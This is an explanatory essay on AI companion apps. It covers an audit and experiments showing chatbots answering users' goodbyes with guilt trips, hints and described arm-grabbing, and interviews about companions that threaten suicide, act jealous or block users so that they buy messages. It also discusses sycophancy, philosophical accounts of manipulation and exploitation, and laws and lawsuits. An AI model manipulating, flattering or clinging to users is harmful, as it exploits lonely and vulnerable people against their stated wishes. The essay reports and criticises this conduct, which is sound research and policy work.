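The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies. Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, never replied manipulatively. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

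The 37% includes some mild replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might at the end of a party, which happened in about a third of the manipulative replies. But about one in eight described physically restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm. Users create the characters on Character.AI, so some of these replies may reflect the choices of a character's author more than those of the company.

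Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its 2023 reward rule penalized goodbyes. Either rewarding engagement does not reliably produce clingy farewells, or the company had changed its methods.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

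| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Likely to give up the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

People who got the hint sent more than 14 times as many messages as those who got the neutral goodbye. The difference was fewer than four short messages and about 80 seconds.

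The hint worked mainly by making people curious. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, against 51 for the others, but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The forceful replies made people angry, and some wrote back to object. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had carried on. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One participant reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

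The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that such replies delay people's departure. It is weaker evidence about why, because the researchers measured people's emotions afterwards and did not vary them. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so we can't tell how well the tactics would work on someone who had their own reason to leave.

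The most effective tactic, hinting at something more to say, did no measurable damage to the app's reputation. People were no more likely to give up an app that did this than one that said a neutral goodbye. Companies may therefore learn to avoid pleading and arm-grabbing, which drive customers away, but they have little commercial reason to avoid the hint.

### Companions that discourage a break-up

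Ending a relationship with an AI companion can be harder than ending a conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), published in September, draws on interviews with 16 people, apparently the same people interviewed for the researchers' study of AI romance. Thirteen of them also shared extracts from their chats.

One woman planned to delete Replika after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. A companion on Character.AI threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up, which frightened her although she knew it wasn't a person. Another user began calling her real boyfriend her best friend because her companion acted jealous of him. When she went to see him, she got notifications asking why she was with somebody else.

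A user of the app BIMOBIMO described the clearest link between a companion's behaviour and a user's spending. When she quarrelled with her companion, it would block her, and she had to win it back. She used up her free daily messages much faster during these quarrels and then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that developers design companions to keep users. The interviews support a more limited conclusion, because they show what the companions wrote but not why. For example, another user created the character that threatened suicide and based it on a mentally ill character in a book, so the model may have been playing the part.

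The companions did not always discourage human contact. When the woman with the exams told her Replika that she would like to go out and talk to people, it said that this might be good for her, but that she would always have it. General-purpose chatbots also produced clingy messages. When a student told a companion he had created in ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it said it was worried that he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

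### Whether manipulation needs an intention

If manipulation must be intentional, as Susser and colleagues hold, it is unclear whether these chatbots manipulated anyone. A model might generate pleas to departing users because its training rewarded long conversations, because a developer instructed it to act needy, or because its training data included novels in which lovers plead. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine which of these explains the replies they collected.

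The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation discusses an algorithm that tries different versions of an app and keeps whichever increase engagement. The algorithm could end up using guilt trips that no one chose. Some philosophers would say that only a being with intentions can manipulate, so the algorithm only does something similar. Others would not require intentions. Michael Klenk takes a middle position and argues that manipulators are careless about whether their influence gives people good reasons. A company that rewards long conversations and never checks how its chatbot prolongs them would fit that description.

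Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) similarly argue that a robot's appearance and behaviour can deceive people by creating a harmful illusion of sentience, even if nobody intended it.

Whether the bereaved woman needs protection depends on how the influence works on her. If a guilt trip keeps her up until one in the morning, she loses the same sleep whether or not anyone planned it. How much to blame the company depends on what it knew and what it could have found out. Good intentions are not enough to prevent manipulation, because models can learn to encourage harmful wishes as a by-product of seeking good ratings. Now that researchers have published a simple way to test an app's farewells, a company that doesn't run the test has a poor excuse for not knowing.

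### Simulated affection as deception

Some philosophers object even to artificial companions that don't keep users from leaving. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) criticizes robot pets such as Sony's AIBO, which Sony promoted as a companion "with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow argues that people can benefit greatly from a robot pet only if they mistake it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal. In his view, people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and sentimental affection for a robot violates it. He also holds that makers act wrongly to the extent that their designs rely on or encourage this delusion.

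In *Alone Together* (2011), Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, describes a nursing-home resident, Miriam, whose son had broken off contact with her. Miriam stroked Paro, a robot seal, and consoled it for being sad, which also consoled her. Turkle was troubled that the robot had not understood Miriam. People become attached to whatever seems to need their care, and they may accept a performance of caring in place of real care.

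John Danaher argues in "The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship" (2019) that people can be friends with robots. The usual objection is that a robot has no inner life and so can't wish anyone well. Danaher replies that we never observe a human friend's inner life either. We infer goodwill from how friends consistently behave, so if a robot behaved the same way, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He also argues that a robot that fell short of the highest kind of friendship could still be a pleasant or useful friend, and could add to a person's human friendships without replacing them.

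Danaher is right that behaviour is our main evidence about other minds. But a chatbot's behaviour is weaker evidence, because the chatbot learned its affectionate words from text by people who did care. Present-day companions also do badly by Danaher's own standard, which requires consistent behaviour. In 2023, for example, Replika's companions began acting like strangers overnight because the company had changed its policy.

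A person with dementia is a hard case for both sides. According to The New Atlantis, nursing-home residents with advanced Alzheimer's disease take comfort in touching Paro and talking to it. Suppose one of these residents, a man, believes the seal is alive. The duty Sparrow describes, to see the world accurately, can't bind him if he can no longer fulfil it, so any wrong must lie with those who gave him the robot. But carers often have to choose between accuracy and kindness. If he asked for his dead wife every morning, many would say she was out rather than make him grieve again.

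If the robot seal calms the fisherman, and his daughter visits as often as before, it is hard to say how anyone has wronged him. If the home cuts its staff because the seal keeps him quiet, he loses human company and may not be able to complain. *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) objects to this kind of substitution. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) adds that a future in which robots provided all such care would be a dystopia even if the residents were happy, because welfare involves more than happiness. Danaher's argument helps less here, because the fisherman thinks the robot is a seal and so has not judged a robot to be a good friend.

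If the bereaved woman knows that her chatbot is a program and doubts that it feels anything, its affectionate words don't deceive her. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) compares affection for robot pets with feelings for fictional characters. Someone who cries over a novel is not deluded, and the woman may not be either. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, yet he was deeply moved when she wished she could cook for him.

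The comparison with fiction has limits. Novelists don't insist that their heroines exist, but one participant's companion told her that its existence was simply the truth. Knowing that a chatbot is a program also protects a user from the deception that worries Sparrow but not from manipulation, because she may still not know what its developers rewarded it for. If the woman doesn't realise that a reward model selected tonight's question because it was likely to keep her talking, the influence is hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense.

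### The exploitation argument

Companion apps could exploit lonely people even if the apps benefit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's point that exploitation can leave both sides better off. If someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, the hiker is better off than if the seller had never appeared, but worse off than if she had paid a fair price. The price is unfair regardless of who gains more. If she values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the combined gain.

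The argument against companion companies has five premises:

1. The company optimises its product for engagement.
2. Engagement can diverge from users' interests.
3. The divergence is worst for vulnerable users.
4. The company profits from the divergence.
5. Profiting in this way is unfair.

If all five are true, the company takes unfair advantage of vulnerable people for its own gain, which is exploitation.

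Chai's and Meta's own papers support the first premise, but it fits apps that show advertisements or charge for extra messages better than apps that charge a flat monthly fee. Each reply costs money to compute, so a company that charges a flat fee earns most from subscribers who hardly ever write. It still wants to discourage them from cancelling, but it gains little from keeping them chatting late at night.

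The farewell experiments support the second premise, since people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it. In the month-long British trial, relationship-seeking models made people more attached without improving their emotional or social health. Defenders can appeal to users' autonomy by arguing that adults may spend their time as they like, even on things that do them no good, and that someone who keeps returning to a chatbot may know its value to them better than a researcher does. *Autonomy and online manipulation* strengthens this reply by arguing that people can be fully autonomous even while being manipulated, so critics need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy. Indeed, most of the people who kept talking to Jessie still insisted that they were leaving.

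This is a good reason to let adults use companions, but it does little to justify measuring users' interests by engagement, because respecting the woman's choices means listening when she says goodbye. A company could ask users how much time they want to spend on the app and then help them stick to it.

The third premise has less evidence behind it. Williams and colleagues showed that training on user feedback can teach a model to single out vulnerable users, but those users were simulated. The survey of Character.AI users provided no evidence that companionship use is worse for people with few confidants. Isolated people may benefit most, because they have the fewest alternatives. The farewell experiments did not compare lonely people with others.

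However, the argument does not need this premise. The desert case shows that exploitation can occur without harm, so it does not depend on the most vulnerable users suffering the most. It is enough that vulnerable users find it hard to refuse bad terms, and a person with nobody else to talk to is in a weak position to refuse.

As for the fourth premise, BIMOBIMO's paywall turned a user's distress directly into revenue, though only one user reported this. Chai sells advertisements, so its gains in retention are valuable too. Manipulation can also drive customers away, as the ratings of the pleading and arm-grabbing replies suggest, but hinting at something more to say did not have this effect. Some AI companies lose money, but a company can exploit people without making an overall profit, just as a sweatshop that goes bankrupt has still exploited its workers.

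The fifth premise is the most disputed. If the woman would otherwise lie awake with nobody to talk to, a needy companion may be the best option she has, and it seems odd to condemn a company for offering her something better than nothing. One answer draws on Wertheimer, who held that a fair price is what goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Few well-informed customers with several companions to choose from would pay extra for one that makes them feel guilty about going to bed, and Flourish is evidence that developers can build a chatbot that lets people leave a conversation freely. On this account, the fair alternative to a needy companion is one that isn't needy.

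John Locke's example of a ship's anchor fits companion apps even better than the bottle of water. Locke thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because everyone there faced the same market price. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually cost 100, just because the captain could not do without it. An attached user is like the captain, because she can't buy the same companion elsewhere.

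Some philosophers would still disagree. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation depends on an earlier injustice, and the woman may be lonely without anyone having wronged her. On this view, a company that charged her a high price for comfort would not be exploiting her. But if the company manipulated her into depending on its product, it committed the earlier injustice itself. The accusation of exploitation is therefore strongest against a company that helped create the need it profits from.

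### Products the argument reaches

The argument applies most clearly to a companion app that rewards its model for long conversations, earns money from each additional message, and pressures lonely users to stay. PolyBuzz and Talkie resemble such an app, since both carried advertisements, sold extras and replied manipulatively to more than half of the goodbyes. Their training methods aren't public, so it is only an inference that they reward their models for long conversations.

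Replika and other apps that rely heavily on subscriptions are a less clear case. They have less reason to prolong each conversation, but they can still profit from a companion that makes cancelling feel like abandoning someone. Whether such an app exploits people depends largely on how it treats users who want to leave and whether it raises the price once they are attached.

The argument also applies to general-purpose assistants, because many people use them for company and user feedback can lead them to flatter users. But a company that earns most of its money from programmers and offices has less to gain from keeping lonely people talking. For these products, the argument depends on whether the company rewards engagement or approval at users' expense, and it would be stronger if the company started selling advertisements in personal conversations.

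The argument does not apply to Flourish, which let every user leave and sold no extras at the time of the audit. It is also weak against a robot pet that a family buys once, because the maker earns nothing more when the owner spends longer with it. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) attacks the marketing of such robots to older people, including a robot dog called Jennie whose maker, Tombot, is seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Sparrow's objection may still apply to Jennie if its owner mistakes it for a real dog. Exploitation would become the better objection if Tombot began charging a monthly fee to keep the robot working.

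## Design goals and legal duties that protect users

A company that trains its models to maximize users' approval or time spent can harm users without meaning to. To prevent this, it needs a better training target or a limit on what the model may do. Lawmakers can also require protections that companies would not otherwise adopt.

### Alternatives to immediate approval

If the bereaved woman asks whether to send her brother a furious message about the house, she may like being told to send it but regret sending it by the weekend. A company could use *delayed ratings*, asking her a week later whether the advice was good. It would have to record which advice she got and persuade her to answer after she had lost interest. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues avoided the wait by simulating the consequences of a chatbot's shopping advice before collecting ratings of it. Models trained on these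 ratings misled shoppers less than models trained on immediate ratings.

A model could still score well by driving away the people it harms. Suppose 1,000 people get cautious advice and 700 are glad of it a week later, while another 1,000 get flattering advice and only 500 are glad. Half of the glad users in each group answer the survey, as do half of those who regret the cautious advice. But only 50 of the 500 who regret the flattering advice answer, because most of them have stopped using the chatbot. The cautious advice then gets 350 good ratings out of 500, or 70%, and the flattering advice gets 250 out of 300, or 83%. Delayed ratings involve little paternalism because users still judge the advice themselves, though a model that learns from other people's regrets may withhold advice that a user would have been glad of.

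A company could also train for *choices that users endorse on reflection*. It could ask a user on a Sunday morning how long she wants to talk each evening, then measure how often she keeps to that limit and whether she still approves of it a month later. A model rewarded for this could improve its score by talking her into raising the limit, without changing her evenings, so the company should ask her outside the chat. If she calmly says that two hours a night suits her, the company has to accept it. Deciding that she hasn't really reflected because her answer seems unwise would be paternalistic.

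*Measured wellbeing* requires questionnaires over several weeks and a comparison group, so it is practical mainly for choosing between finished models. A model could improve the scores by lowering people's expectations, since someone who stops wanting friends may feel less lonely. This target also carries the greatest risk of paternalism, because the company has to decide what counts as doing well, and someone who is happy living in isolation may disagree with its definition.

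*Limits on relationship-seeking behaviour* restrict what the model does without measuring the user's feelings. An AI judge can rate how strongly each reply invites a bond, as in the tests by Kirk and colleagues. A model could pass by avoiding pet names and declarations of love while still hinting, whenever a user says good night, that it has something more to tell them. The limits also deny some adults a kind of companion they want, but most users would probably lose little, because relationship-seeking behaviour brought people no measurable benefit in the month-long British trial.

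Limiting how personal a reply can be is safer than rewarding the model for being impersonal. Training stops pushing the model to be less personal once its replies fall within the limit, whereas a reward would keep making it colder.

### What companies tell their models to do

Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, its models should support users' ties to other people and avoid language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI added this guidance in October 2025, the same month it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

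In tests published by OpenAI, automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. The results from experts were less impressive. They judged answers to difficult conversations and found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, which is equivalent to 29 bad answers instead of 50. The two comparisons use different older models, so they don't contradict each other, but the 97% figure probably makes the problem look closer to solved than it was.

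Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. It allows Claude to let users rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

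Anthropic has published a test of sycophancy, which can increase reliance but is a different problem. In December 2025 it put its models into the middle of real conversations that had already gone wrong and checked whether they would correct course. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributed the difference partly to a trade-off with warmth, and said that Haiku's readiness to disagree could feel excessive.

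Character.AI relies more on restricting access. It displays a notice that its characters are not real people, notifies users after an hour on the app, and in November 2025 ended open-ended chats for users under 18. It announced these measures without any test of whether they reduce reliance.

Training may achieve only part of what a company's written standard sets out. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a model might encourage a lonely user to ring a friend when her message resembles its training examples, but plead with her to stay when it is playing a jealous boyfriend. OpenAI's 97% comes from conversations selected because they were recognisably about reliance, so it is weak evidence about those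 where reliance is harder to recognise. The result of Anthropic's test is consistent with Lindsey's warning, because the same models had done much better than their predecessor in ordinary audits.

This is a strong reason to test models in long conversations and role-play, and to let outsiders do some of the testing, but a weaker reason to give up on changing how models behave. Steering, for instance, withstood simulated pressure from users much better than written instructions did, although it also affected sycophancy.

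### The law in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Harm it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots, with extra duties to known minors | Notice that the chatbot is not human if people might be misled; suicide protocol; break reminders for minors | Mistaking a program for a person; suicide |
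| California, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 | Users under 18 | Risk assessments, time limits, limits on flattery and romance | Dependence, isolation and self-harm |
| New York, Article 47 | In force since 5 November 2025 | Users of AI companions, of any age | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Mistaking a program for a person; suicide |
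| New York, Article 48 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Users under 18 of almost any chatbot | Ban on twelve "unsafe" features | Simulated relationships, as well as self-harm and sexual content |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | The public in mainland China, when using services for ongoing emotional interaction | Safety assessments, easy exit, no induced dependence | Addiction, manipulation and loss of real relationships |
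| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | In force since 2 February 2025 | People affected by AI systems in the EU | Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting certain vulnerabilities | Distorted decisions that cause significant harm |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened 11 September 2025 | Seven companies | Answers to the Commission's questions | Possible harm to children and teenagers |

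California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may well cover a general-purpose assistant that people also confide in. An injured user can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

New York's first companion law has a narrower definition. According to the New York State Senate, an AI companion remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A company might avoid the law by dropping the unprompted questions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

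Both states have since passed stricter laws for children. California named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), default settings limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day and turn off notifications and long-term memory, and only a parent can change them. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship.

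If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents and that OpenAI supported the law. The duty to alert parents is narrower than Lecher describes, because a company can provide the crisis line instead when it finds such a threat.

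SB 1119 has two weaknesses. First, it deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so those duties should lapse on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect. Their replacements start only on 1 July. Read literally, the two laws will require no break reminders for children during those six months. Second, SB 1119 exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from independent audits until 2032. That probably exempts most specialist companion apps, although their users seem to form the most intense attachments.

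New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), goes further by banning features that make a chatbot seem like a person. For users under 18, a chatbot may not flatter, present opinions as its own, imply a personal relationship, or use personal information from an earlier session. Suppose a girl of 15 tells a chatbot on Monday that her father has died, and on Tuesday writes, "I can't do this any more." Without Monday's conversation, the chatbot could mistake this for a complaint about homework. In the British trial, memory made little difference to attachment, so the ban on using earlier sessions could do children considerable harm with very little protective benefit.

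In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck tells Levy (2026) that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Companies that face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation may make their chatbots colder than the law requires, or exclude children.

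China's rules address dependence in adults as well. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence, or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly. After every two consecutive hours of use, it must remind users how long they have been using it. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind.

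The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service. The rules also forbid content that violates "socialist core values", so they protect the state's interests along with the user's.

The EU AI Act's bans apply to every kind of AI system, but their conditions are hard to meet. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both require that the system materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the company did not intend that effect. A chatbot that uses a hint to keep someone for another 80 seconds would almost certainly not be banned. The listed vulnerabilities do not include loneliness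 or grief, though many lonely people are also old or disabled. Article 50 separately requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

In its inquiry into chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, create characters, test for harm and enforce age limits. The inquiry imposes no duties on how companies design chatbots. The Commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes a separate, wider investigation of AI safety.

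### Lawsuits over the deaths of young users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed its chatbots without adequate safeguards and to draw children into intense relationships, and that her son had become dependent on one. The company argued that the constitution's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. Google denied responsibility for the app.

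In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court has found that the chatbot caused her son's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it, gave him harmful help, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o without enough safety testing and weakened its safeguards. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 reply, the company argued that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use, and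 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The Raines' allegations remain unproven, although supporters of the law named after their son have presented some of them as fact. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, for example, describes his death as following "coaching by ChatGPT". Levy reports that eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults.

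Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote to someone who died, but not what that person would have done without it. A court has to decide whether the product probably contributed to the death, and may have little evidence beyond the transcripts and the family's testimony. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots cause such deaths. They are better evidence that companies need to test how their models respond to distress over weeks of conversation, since the same chat history can contain both a referral to a crisis line and replies that make matters worse.

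### Reminders, exits and age limits

A clear notice at the start of a conversation that the user is talking to an AI is easy to add and corrects a false belief that some users may have, but it is unlikely to prevent dependence. Participants in the British trial became attached to a chatbot they knew to be an AI, and flattery can influence people just as much when they think an AI wrote it.

Reminders every three hours have even less support, because they would not appear during most of the use researchers have studied, such as the few minutes a day in OpenAI's trial. If the bereaved woman talked to a chatbot for 40 minutes every night for a year, she would never see a three-hour reminder, and she would also stay within California's time limits for children.

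The evidence for a duty to let people leave is much better. People stay longer when a chatbot responds manipulatively to their goodbye, and Flourish operates without such responses. Regulators could check compliance by sending an app a few hundred goodbyes. China requires chatbots to let all users exit promptly, while California's new law protects only children from chatbots that discourage breaks. Adults have just as much reason to want this protection, and it restricts only the company.

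Age limits rest more on caution than on evidence, since nearly all the experiments on attachment and dependence involved adults. Lawmakers don't have to wait for proof before protecting children from sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, because neither has a benefit that would justify the risk. A ban on romantic companions for minors is also reasonable, though it would not address the problems that users report with AI coaches and friends.

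Excluding teenagers from chatbots altogether is harder to justify, because some would lose a source of help and not turn to a person instead. Age checks also affect adults, who may have to prove their age before discussing something private. New York's law reduces this burden by requiring a method that does not rely on government ID or that lets users stay anonymous to the company.

### A duty of loyalty

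Lists of banned features become outdated as companies find new ways to keep people talking. A *duty of loyalty* would instead require a company to put users' interests ahead of its own when the two conflict. Lawyers have a similar duty, so they may charge for their time but may not drag out a case to earn more. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed such a duty for companies that hold personal data in "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law" (2021). The argument is stronger for AI companions, because people tell them things they would tell hardly anyone else.

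Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a similar proposal in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). They argued that a company can't be loyal to its users when its profits depend on holding their attention, since its directors also owe duties to shareholders. The duty would therefore force some companies to change how they make money, which may be what its supporters want. A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about what is in users' interests. If the woman wants to talk until two in the morning, judges might disagree about whether a loyal chatbot would keep her company or tell her to go to bed.

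None of the laws compared here imposes a general duty of loyalty. The evidence supports a narrower duty that avoids most of the dispute about what is good for people. It would forbid companies from using what people confide in order to keep them on the product longer or get them to spend more, against their stated wishes. Companies that reward their models for engagement would also have to measure whether users become lonelier or more dependent, and act on the results. Unlike a notice or a ban on flattery, this duty could apply to the company that raised the price of the woman's companion because it knew she couldn't bear to lose it.
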